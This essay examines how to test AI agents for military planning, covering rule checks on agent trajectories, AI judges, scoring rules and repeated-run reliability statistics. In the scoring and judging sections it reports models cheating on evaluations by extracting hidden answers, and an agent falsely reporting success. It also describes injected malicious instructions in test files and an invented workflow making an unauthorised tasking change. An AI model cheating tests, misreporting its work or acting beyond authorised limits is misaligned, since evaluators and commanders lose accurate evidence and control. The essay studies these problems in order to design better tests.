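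The auditors recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. A GAO representative said the department hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

The US military services have their own test organisations, and the division mostly provides guidance and coordination, so its three people don't test all of the military's AI. But a team testing agents lacks guidance more than anything else, and with seven empty posts the division is poorly placed to help write it.

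The auditors also surveyed officials about ten selected uses of AI, some of them agentic. KJZZ reported that six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, when officials may not yet know the answer. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the review, Alissa Czyz, distinguished from a department instruction. The manual, however, requires a monitoring plan as part of a programme's test strategy, so for any system it covers, not having a plan by the time of the operational test would break a binding rule.

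The office that wrote the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He argued that a review had found redundant work that no law required. The office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list, and it would also have to extend the manual to generative AI. If the work was redundant, a smaller staff may approve plans as well as before, but it seems unlikely to update the manual any sooner.

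### Agents that staff build, and how much testing each needs

Most military agents may never reach a test organisation, because staff build them for their own use on GenAI.mil, a general AI platform. Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents there. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the platform's users at 80,000 in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. As an example of its use, he cited a report to Congress that would take five hours to draft instead of 200.

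The manual covers systems that the department acquires, which doesn't include an agent that a sergeant builds in an afternoon. The sergeant also has no programme manager to plan a test or test agency to run one. Testing every such agent centrally isn't practical either. At one hour each, testing 60,000 agents would take about 30 people a year, and many of the agents would have changed before the testers reached them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is building a "playbook" for developing agents quickly and securely, which could at least give their owners some common practices.

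Test effort has to depend on what could go wrong. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers already set the scope of an operational test by assessing the risk to the mission and the user. In 2026 the US cyber agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies similarly advised starting agents on low-risk tasks.

In an invented scheme for the brigade, the owner of an agent that tidies up meeting notes spends an hour trying it out. An agent that gives planners stock figures goes through a few hundred automated runs with known answers, which a named person repeats after every change. For a workflow that drafts convoy plans, the brigade adds independent testers, situations the developer has never seen, and trials with a real planning staff. If the workflow could also send the order to the drivers, the testers would have to include hostile inputs and show that an officer can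 stop the workflow in time.

The level of testing should depend on where the agent's output goes, more than on how simple the agent looks. Suppose the sergeant's agent reads emails from the depots and turns them into a stock table for his own use. A month later, a planning officer connects the table to the resupply workflow. Nobody has changed the agent, but a convoy now depends on it. Each new connection like this should trigger a new assessment, and the brigade will need a record of which agents feed which others.

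Small errors can also add up across a large platform. If 1.5 million people each asked for one figure a day and one in a thousand was wrong, the platform would produce 1,500 wrong figures a day. Scattered errors might do little harm. But if the platform misread the same date format everywhere, every depot's figures could be wrong in the same direction, and comparing depots wouldn't reveal the error.

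Starting with low-risk tasks lets staff learn how agents fail and lets engineers find faults in permissions and record-keeping while the consequences are small. It provides much less evidence about riskier tasks. For example, if a model produces good meeting notes for six months, a commander still has almost no evidence about whether it will detect that Depot B is empty.

Someone also has to decide how risky each use is. Owners will be tempted to rate their own agents low-risk, particularly when their superiors measure how fast they deploy. Requiring an officer's final approval shouldn't automatically lower the rating, since the Patriot crews had the power to stop both shootdowns and didn't use it. JSP 936 partly addresses the problem by sending riskier projects to more senior people, but that only works if somebody other than the owner checks the first rating. In the US department, the Responsible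 AI Division would be an obvious choice to do this if it had the staff.

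## Force allocation: judging the whole run instead of the final answer

However much they test a workflow, testers must be able to tell a good run from a bad one. This is especially hard when the workflow helps decide which units go where. Richard and colleagues use such a system as one of their scenarios. It tracks the status, readiness and availability of units across a theatre, queries reporting and logistics systems to stay current, and proposes new tasks for units without waiting for the commander to ask.

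In the example, the system makes two proposals. One moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another, which is harmless. The other reassigns the unit that is screening the main force (watching for the enemy to prevent a surprise attack). The main force is due to move in an hour, so it would have no screen when it is most vulnerable.

### Why the two proposals look alike

Testers would normally sort the proposals into classes and test one or two examples from each. Sorting by input could put both proposals in the same class, because both could start from the same kind of message, such as a report that a unit is available. Sorting by output would also put them together, because both list a unit, an old task, a new task and a start time. A tester who happened to pick the maintenance unit would then pass the whole class.

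A longer list of test cases wouldn't help much, because 60 units, 12 possible tasks and 24 hourly start times give 17,280 ways to reassign a single unit and more than 140 million ways to reassign two. The number of hours until the main force moves would be a useful boundary to test, but testers first have to realise that it matters for a screening unit and not for a maintenance unit.

The two proposals differ in the unit's current task and the time. Testers therefore need rules on who may approve a change, what the workflow must check first, and when a change is not allowed. The rules on authority need particular care. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent has whatever authority its tools give it, regardless of what a commander has authorised. For example, a workflow that can write to the live tasking system can reassign any unit in it.

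### Comparing the result with a reference answer

The simplest oracle is a reference answer that testers write in advance. It works well for a question like how many trucks a unit has. But an allocation problem may have several good answers, and a grader that accepts only one of them will mark good runs as failures.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) measured this problem on civilian web tasks such as shopping and updating schedules. It compared expert verdicts with those of the automatic checks in five benchmarks, which mostly look at the final answer or the final state of a web page. The checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One check expected the name of a national park and failed an agent that gave the correct name in a full sentence. The checks were better at avoiding false passes, and experts agreed with 83.8% of the checks' passes.

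Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a more extreme example. The company's Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after staff fixed the grading and some unclear tasks and gave the model less restrictive agent software. Some of that gain came from the new software rather than the grading fixes.

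Once a system is in service, testers have no reference answer for the situation at hand. They can still compare two runs that differ in one respect, such as whether a particular note is in memory, and look for the step at which the runs diverge. Richard and colleagues regard this comparison as indirect evidence. It can show that the note changed the allocation, but not which allocation was better.

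### Having experts review each step

An experienced officer can judge every step of the trajectory, including mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule about. If a test has 200 runs of 40 steps each, and each step takes a minute to judge, one officer needs about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks.

Experts also disagree. Lù and colleagues had a second expert mark one agent's runs on one benchmark, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. Those tasks had fairly clear goals, so officers would probably disagree more often about whether it was worth exposing a flank to hold a bridge.

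Anthropic advises testers to use tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to rewrite the others. Having two officers separately mark the same 20 runs before the main test would be a low-effort way to find unclear criteria. But dropping every case on which the officers disagree would remove the hard military decisions from the test. It seems better to keep those cases and report the disagreement.

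### Checking rules on the recorded trajectory

Software can check some rules automatically if the trajectory records the relevant events. Here are three invented rules for the force-allocation workflow:

| Rule | In plain language | As simple logic |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The workflow may change a unit's task only after the commander has approved that change | IF change(unit, task) at time t, THEN approve(unit, task) before t |
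| Order | The workflow must read a unit's current task before proposing a new one | IF propose(unit, task) at time t, THEN read(unit) before t |
| Timing | In the six hours before the main force moves, the workflow may not propose or make a change that takes a unit off screening, unless another unit has taken over | IF propose or change(unit, task) at time t, AND the unit is screening, AND the main force moves within 6 hours of t, THEN relieved(unit) before t |

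In the original example, the timing rule passes the proposal to transfer the maintenance unit and fails the proposal to reassign the screening unit.

The rules can also catch a bad step in a run that ends well. In another invented run, the main force moves at 0600 and the commander needs a company to guard a bridge:

1. At 0500 the workflow reads the current tasks of two companies. The reserve company is free, and the scout company is screening the main force.
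2. At 0502 it changes the scouts' task to guarding the bridge in the live tasking system, so that the system will calculate their travel time.
3. At 0504 it sees that the journey would take too long, and changes the scouts' task back to screening.
4. At 0506 it proposes the reserve company.
5. At 0510 the commander approves.
6. At 0511 the workflow changes the reserve company's task.

The reserve company is the right choice, so this run would pass a check against a reference answer. The run also follows the order rule. However, step 2 breaks the authority rule, because the commander hadn't approved any change to the scouts' task, and the timing rule, because the main force was due to move in 58 minutes. For two minutes the tasking system contained an order for the scouts to leave, and they might have gone if they had looked at it then.

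The authority rule also flags step 3, although putting the scouts back was right. The order rule is too lax, because a reading from last week would satisfy it. Testers usually discover problems like these only when they apply a rule to real trajectories, so they should try the rules on some before the test that counts.

According to Richard and colleagues, such rules are especially useful when the text varies from run to run, because they apply to actions and changes of state. A rule still works after a supplier replaces the model. It mainly requires a log that records each event in a consistent form. If the tasking system logs only "record updated", without the old and new tasks, software can't check the timing rule.

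Anthropic warns against checking that an agent follows a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find good routes that the test's designers didn't expect. The company thinks grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. In one flight-booking test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written.

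This is good advice for most of the path. The testers don't need to care whether the workflow reads the reserve company's status before or after the scouts'. But they do need to find any loophole in the rules on who may move a unit, even when the result is good. The three rules allow for both concerns because they forbid a few steps and require one check without prescribing a path.

### Using an AI model as judge

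Testers can also have another language model judge the trajectory against a written set of criteria (a rubric). This model works much faster than an officer and can apply criteria that nobody can write as code, such as whether the reasons for a proposal fit the commander's intent.

The main test of such judges on agent trajectories again comes from Lù and colleagues, who collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models. Six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. The researchers then compared the assessments of 12 AI judges with those of the experts.

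No judge reached 70% precision. Experts considered about 30% of the runs passed by even the best judge to be failures. Judges tended to be too generous, while the benchmarks' own automatic checks were too strict. For one GPT-4o agent on the WebArena benchmark, the success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to an AI judge, and 25.6% according to the automatic checks.

Precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed. On the three benchmarks for which Lù and colleagues compare success rates, no agent succeeded more than 55.1% of the time. The same judge would have higher precision with a workflow that nearly always succeeds, because there would be fewer bad runs to pass by mistake. But it might still miss a large share of those bad runs, which are the ones a military tester most needs to find.

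The results on side effects are more worrying for the bridge example, because the scouts' unnecessary two-minute reassignment was a side effect. When a judge based on the small model GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. It also missed between a quarter and two thirds of the side effects the experts found, depending on what information it received.

Some judges relied on the agent's own account of its work. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed the run. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so current judges may well do better. Richard and colleagues cite a different kind of judge that gathers its own evidence from the environment before scoring. It came close to human reliability on software tasks. In the bridge example, such a judge could query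 the tasking system's history instead of relying on the workflow's account of what it did.

#### When the rubric changes

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a safety policy changes an LLM judge's verdict. They gave judges the policy and recorded agent trajectories, and asked whether the behaviour was safe. Then they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, accepting a rewrite only if three people independently agreed that it preserved six features, including the exceptions and the burden of proof. Because judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, they also ran the identical prompt three times and subtracted this background variation.

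They tested four small, cheap models of the kind developers use for bulk judging. Across all equivalent rewrites, 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts changed beyond the background rate, and the lowest figure was too small to distinguish from chance. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of one model's verdicts. Reordering clauses and switching between active and passive sentences changed 10.4% of another model's verdicts.

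When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. The judges were clearly responding to the policy, so these results don't really support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. But an error of several percentage points would still matter a great deal in a test with a 95% threshold.

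A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than when given the same prompt again, so its changes were probably random variation and not caused by the wording. A tester would have a wrong verdict whatever the cause. The model changed its verdict on about 6% of repeats, and 31% of its changes were on cases that humans considered clear.

The policies Weng and colleagues tested were also fairly simple, and none of their rubrics had hundreds of clauses. Military rules on the use of force can have many exceptions, so the sensitivity to where exceptions appear may matter more in military tests than in theirs.

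*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a cruder test, on health conversations, in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the conversation unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the test is easy to copy. The force-allocation testers could give their judge a few known runs with the authority rule reversed and see whether its verdicts change.

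#### When the agent's reasoning changes

A trajectory usually includes the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict can change when researchers rewrite only the reasoning and leave every action unchanged. Richard and colleagues cite the work for an increase of up to 90% in false-positive rates (how often judges pass failed runs). They don't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. Starting from a rate of 10%, a relative increase of 90% would give 19%, while an increase of 90 percentage points would give 100%.

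An enemy who could influence what the workflow writes could therefore make bad runs look good. Testers can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the actions and the tools' responses. But that record would show that the workflow reassigned the scouts without showing that it did so to calculate a travel time.

Richard and colleagues think AI judges are better suited to exploring and sorting trajectories than to certifying a system. This seems right on the current evidence. A judge could read 5,000 runs of the force-allocation workflow and pick out 200 for officers to examine. The officers should also read a random sample of the runs it did not pick, to find out what it misses.

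### The international agent-testing exercise

Government AI institutes have run into the same problems. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise by a network of institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, more than to rank models. The UK led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

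The Singapore-led strand used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. The tools were simulated so that an agent couldn't do real damage. The judges and human annotators assessed the agent's whole trajectory, including its reasoning and tool calls.

Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and only an outright refusal counted as a pass. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. A third group contained innocent tasks with a trap, such as a request to send information to someone whose name matched two people in the address book. The same problem could easily arise in a military workflow, since several battalions may each have an A Company.

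The pass rules gave some very different runs the same result. An agent failed if it couldn't get its tools to work on one of the innocent tasks, and it also failed if it sent a password to the wrong person. A test team that wants separate results for safety and reliability would also have to record why each run failed.

The organisers also measured how often the AI judges and human annotators disagreed on pass or fail. Two design choices probably made this disagreement rate too low. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. The calculation also left out runs that the annotators couldn't assess, which were often the hardest. The force-allocation testers could avoid the first problem by hiding the AI verdicts until the officers have finished.

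Some disagreement would remain even then. In a follow-up, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) noted that human and automated evaluations may differ because people hold different opinions about a task and its context. If two officers disagree about how much risk a commander would accept, a better judge won't resolve it, so the commander has to state the acceptable risk in the rubric.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

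Even if the testers know exactly what happened in every run, they still have to decide how to count a run like the one at the bridge, which reached a good answer by taking a forbidden step.

This decision can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

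The table compares METR's estimates with an invented set of 100 force-allocation runs. The workflow reached a good answer using only permitted steps in 60 runs, a good answer using a forbidden step in 20, and a bad answer in 20.

| How testers count a good answer reached by a forbidden step | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) | Success rate in the invented runs |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 60% |
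| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 75% |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | 80% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. METR had other evidence suggesting that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the figure of over 270 hours was probably much too high. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

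For force allocation, counting a breach of the authority rule as a failure seems clearly right. Leaving such runs out can remove the most important cases. When METR did this, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks. If a workflow takes forbidden shortcuts mostly when time is short, the remaining runs would show only how it behaves when there is no hurry.

A single success rate also doesn't show why runs failed. A workflow that never broke a rule but gave 40 bad answers would score 60%, the same as the workflow in the table. Tighter permissions might fix most of the problems in the table's workflow but wouldn't help the other one. It would be better to report all three counts and to set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results. Repeated-run trials address how far figures from 100 runs can be trusted.

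### Blocking a forbidden step before it happens

A rule that testers apply to a finished trajectory can also prevent violations during the run. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each action when the model's output becomes a tool call. In the bridge example, the checker would receive the request to change the scouts' task at 0502, find no approval and block the call. The workflow would then have to get the travel time another way, perhaps from a copy of the tasking system.

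In some designs, engineers write an explicit policy on what the agent may do and prove mathematically, before any run, that the policy has the properties they want. During a run, the software only has to compare each action with the policy, which is quick. Other designs only require the agent to comply with at least a stated probability, because a model with variable outputs won't comply every time. That might be enough for the order rule, but for the authority rule a commander would presumably want a block that works every time.

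Testers should record the refused calls too. If the workflow tries to reassign units without approval in 30 of 100 runs and the checker stops it each time, nothing bad happens, but the system's safety depends entirely on the checker. If somebody later gives the workflow an email tool, it could write to the scouts directly, and a checker that covers only the tasking system wouldn't block the message. Richard and colleagues add that evaluations of such constraints have so far covered a narrow range of operating conditions.

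These checks work for limits that someone can state exactly. Software can look up whether a unit is screening and when the main force moves, but not whether the main force is "adequately protected", which depends on the ground, the enemy and how much risk the commander will accept. For the same reason, Richard and colleagues recommend formal proofs for the limits of the mission envelope but not for the mission goal.

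Even an exact limit depends on correct data. Suppose that at 0700 the tasking system shows the main force moving at 1400, but the commander has just brought the move forward to 0800 by radio. The checker calculates that seven hours remain when there is only one, so the timing rule lets the scouts go.

The limit can also be wrong for the situation. If an enemy column appeared near the bridge, the commander might have good reason to send the scouts there and leave the main force without a screen for an hour. A checker can make sure that the commander, not the workflow, makes that decision, but it can't tell whether the decision is right. Experiments with operators would have to test whether officers catch bad proposals. A checker also can't block an omission. If the workflow never mentions that the reserve company is free, it makes no forbidden call, and the commander unknowingly chooses from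 a worse list of options.

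## Repeated-run trials: how reliable the chain is and how many tests can show it

In the invented force-allocation test, the workflow reached a good answer using only permitted steps in 60 of 100 runs. If the testers repeated all 100 runs without changing anything, they would probably get a slightly different figure, because agents rarely do the same thing twice. Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated runs of the same test article on the same task. It affects how many steps a chain can have and still be dependable, and how many runs a team needs to support a claim. The figures below assume the testers have already agreed on what counts as a pass.

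### How much agents vary between identical runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with airline customers. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature to zero, which turns off the deliberate randomness in how it picks words. Results still varied because of factors such as rounding differences and how busy the supplier's servers were.

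The agents mostly chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. So the force-allocation workflow might follow the order rule in one run and break it in the next, even with the same request and data.

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1 because the outcome is the same every time, so the score means little without the success rate.

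On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of runs and scored 0.795 for consistency of outcomes, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The newer GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% and scored 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Accuracy rose by 19 points, but consistency rose by only 0.034. An agent would score about 0.829 if one run in five had a different outcome from the rest on 7 of the 26 tasks, and all five runs agreed on the other 19.

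Princeton's team corrected the formula for these scores after several readers noticed that it gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team also found that agents could look up some GAIA answers in a file they could access or on public websites, and it blocked access to both.

Other studies find that the variation is concentrated in a minority of tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's Astra Max ran five times on 29 science tasks, and four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs. If military workflows behave similarly, they will give the same result every time in most situations and unpredictable results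 in a few, and an average success rate won't show which situations those are.

Variation can also mislead a team that is choosing between models. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave 105 maths problems to eight models three times each. Grok-4 changed its answer on about 10% of problems and the GPT-4 models on about 35%. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the single-run ranking ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three-run ranking. These were older models answering questions without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, so the percentages don't carry over to current agents. But a brigade that tests two similar models only once each could still pick the worse one.

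Newer agents also vary from run to run. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built on 2026 models analysed the same financial data three times and had to reach a yes-or-no conclusion each time. All three conclusions matched in only 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

Repeated runs with identical wording probably understate the variation a headquarters would see, because two staff officers will rarely phrase the same request the same way. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the tasks without changing their meaning, and some models did noticeably worse.

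### Long chains of steps

Suppose the resupply workflow takes 20 steps and each is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and no step can repair an earlier one, the whole chain is right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If each step is right 95% of the time, the chain is right only 36% of the time. For the chain to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

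Real agents can recover from some errors. If the workflow checked every step and repaired four out of five errors, each step's success rate would rise from 95% to 99%, and the success rate of a 20-step chain would rise from 36% to 82%. A good check may therefore improve reliability as much as a much better model would.

How well agents recover from a fault depends on whether they can detect it. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately caused time-outs, refused connections and similar faults in tool calls, and most agents did almost as well as they had without them. But a time-out produces an error message, which prompts the agent to try again. A four-day-old stock report gives no such prompt because it looks like a current one.

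The formula is also wrong when several errors have the same cause. If one bad stock report makes all 20 steps wrong in 5% of runs, and nothing goes wrong in the rest, each step is still right 95% of the time, but so is the whole chain, rather than the 36% the formula gives. Shared causes make safeguards less reliable, however. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss only 1% of them. If both rely on the same stock report, they could both miss the same 10%.

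A team can use the formula to estimate how good the steps need to be, but to find out how reliable the chain is, it should run the whole chain repeatedly and count how often it succeeds.

Measured results for longer tasks show the same pattern. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about 3 hours at 80%. Someone who needs success four times in five would have to give the model tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

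The upper figure is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks, and The Decoder reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR gets both horizons from a curve fitted across many tasks, so an 80% horizon of 3 hours doesn't mean that a model will complete every 3-hour task in four runs out of five. It may always complete some of them and never complete others. The figures also come mostly from software and research tasks. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a planning workflow could have a very different horizon.

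### Success once or success every time

If a workflow succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it will almost always succeed at least once in eight runs, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). AI researchers call the probability of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the probability that all k runs succeed pass^k.

Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is a reasonable measure for a programmer who can check the attempts automatically and keep one that works. A brigade usually gets one plan and can't tell by looking whether it's good, so it needs a workflow that succeeds every time. A pass@8 score in a supplier's brochure is very weak evidence of that.

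The 43% figure assumes that runs fail independently of one another. Suppose instead that the workflow always succeeds in nine situations out of ten and always fails in the tenth, perhaps because it can't read one depot's reports. Its average success rate is still 90%, but it now succeeds in all eight runs in 90% of situations. Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistent failures like this are much easier to manage, because users can find and work around them. In this example, the brigade could telephone the depot.

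### How many flawless runs are enough

Testers often want to know how many runs without a failure would support a claim. Say the claim is that the workflow is at least 95% reliable. If its true reliability were exactly 95%, it would get through n independent runs without a failure 0.95ⁿ of the time. The testers need enough runs to make that unlikely, for example less than 5%. In general, for a reliability R and a confidence C:

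n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With R and the confidence level both set at 95%, the answer is 58.4, so the team needs 59 flawless runs. If R is raised to 99%, it needs 299. The 95% confidence level means that a workflow whose reliability is no higher than R would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

If run 40 fails and engineers repair the fault, the repaired workflow is a new test article and the count of runs restarts at zero. Otherwise a team could keep patching and adding to the same count until almost any workflow passed.

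Requiring zero failures can also reject good workflows. A workflow that is 99% reliable has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs, and so of failing a test for 95% reliability. The team can reduce this risk by planning more runs and allowing one failure, since one failure in 93 runs supports the same claim as none in 59. The team has to choose the rule before testing starts, because extending the test to 93 runs after seeing a failure in run 30 gives the workflow two chances to pass.

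### Repeats of the same scenario

The formula treats every run as independent, which is rarely true when a team runs the same scenario many times. If the workflow handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so repeating that scenario provides less information than running a new one.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r. At r = 0, runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. At r = 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way. If a team does n runs in total, with m runs of each scenario, they count as roughly this many independent runs:

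n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The table shows what 300 flawless runs are worth, depending on how the team spreads them.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Worth, if r = 0.5 | Worth, if r = 0.74 | Reliability supported at 95% confidence, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19 runs | 13 runs | About 85% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 runs | 39 runs | Just under 95% |
| 100 | 3 | 150 runs | 121 runs | 98% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 runs | 300 runs | 99% |

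The same number of runs can therefore support a strong claim or a fairly weak one. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated each data-science prompt about 100 times, which shows in detail how unstable a model is on that prompt. But at r = 0.5, 100 repeats of one scenario provide only as much evidence about other scenarios as about two independent runs.

An r of 0.5 may be too optimistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 coding problems, five times with each of two prompts, and found r values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found 0.48 to 0.86 in maths. Neither study used agents. For the small coding agent, variation within tasks made up 34% of the total, which implies an r of about 0.66. The financial research agents' results imply roughly 0.54 to 0.74.

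These values partly reflect how hard the benchmarks were. The coding agent failed most of its tasks on every run, so its repeated runs gave very similar results. A military workflow that nearly always succeeds might have a much lower r if its few failures are random, or a higher one if they all come from one kind of report.

A team can't estimate r from flawless results. If all 300 runs succeed, the results don't vary between runs or between scenarios, so they fit any value of r. The team could estimate r from earlier development runs that included failures, although the repaired workflow may fail in different ways. The safest assumption is r = 1, which means that ten scenarios count as only ten runs, however often the team repeats them.

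Some scenarios are still worth running two or three times. That is enough for a rough estimate of r if there are some failures, and it can expose scenarios that work only some of the time. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, five runs per problem was the best use of money if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. A military scenario that takes two officers a day to write could easily cost more than that. But Zhou and colleagues also found that, for a typical model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by only 14%, so a team with money left over should usually spend it on new scenarios.

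The right margin of error also depends on whether the team wants to make a claim about new problems or only about the ones it tested. When Zhou and colleagues treated all the repeated runs as independent, the margin of error was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems alone. A brigade will nearly always face new situations, so the main concern is a margin that is too narrow.

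### Choosing scenarios from the mission envelope

A hundred scenarios are useful only if they resemble the situations the workflow will encounter. A claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, stated conditions and a known mix of demands on the system. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of the three exists yet for agents in general, since an agent might encounter any website, tool or instruction.

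Test cases are easier to sample for a narrow military workflow. Its mission envelope is the declared role, conditions and limits for testing and using it. If the envelope limits a resupply workflow to planning fuel and water deliveries for up to three battalions from two depots, the testers know the range of tasks to sample from.

A driving test works in a similar way. The examiner can't watch a learner on every road, so the test covers a few junctions, a roundabout and some parking, on a route the learner doesn't know in advance. The licence then covers roads that neither of them has seen, which is reasonable because people who can manage one roundabout can usually manage the next. Agents are less predictable from one situation to a similar one, so testers need more scenarios and a narrower envelope than the analogy suggests.

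To estimate how often the workflow will succeed in service, testers should draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often each condition occurs. Suppose the workflow succeeds 99% of the time on a good network and 70% of the time when the network keeps dropping out. If the network drops out during 10% of requests, overall reliability is 96%, which would meet a 95% standard. If an enemy jams the network during half of them, the same workflow's reliability falls to about 85%. A team that takes its proportions from peacetime exercises will estimate only peacetime reliability, so it should also report the success rate for each condition separately.

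Looking for faults calls for a different selection, because a random sample may contain hardly any unusual combinations. Consider four factors with three levels each: the age of the stock report, the state of the network, the notes in memory and the number of battalions. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine runs are enough to include every pair of levels once:

| Run | Stock report | Network | Memory | Battalions |
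|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today's | Good | Empty | One |
| 2 | Today's | Slow | Two weeks of notes | Two |
| 3 | Today's | Dropping out | Six weeks of notes | Three |
| 4 | Yesterday's | Good | Two weeks of notes | Three |
| 5 | Yesterday's | Slow | Six weeks of notes | One |
| 6 | Yesterday's | Dropping out | Empty | Two |
| 7 | Four days old | Good | Six weeks of notes | Two |
| 8 | Four days old | Slow | Empty | Three |
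| 9 | Four days old | Dropping out | Two weeks of notes | One |

If the workflow fails whenever an old report coincides with a bad network, run 9 should reveal it. But the nine runs include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations of factor levels. If the workflow fails only when the report is four days old, the network is dropping out and the memory holds six weeks of notes, none of them will reveal it. They also will not reveal a problem with a factor that nobody listed, such as two depots with similar names.

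Run-to-run variation can also hide failures, because each pair of conditions appears in only one row. If a pair causes failure in one run out of five, a single run of that row would miss the problem 80% of the time. With ten runs of each row, 90 in all, the tests would miss it about 11% of the time.

The pass rate from these nine rows also doesn't estimate reliability in service, because rare and common combinations count equally. A team could use the rows to find and repair faults, then draw a separate random sample to support a claim about reliability. That claim will need new evidence as the memory and the sources change.

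### Rare, severe failures

An average success rate is a poor guide to failures that are rare but very harmful, such as sending a convoy down a mined road. After 300 flawless independent runs, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a brigade that made 20 plans a day would have one such failure about every five days.

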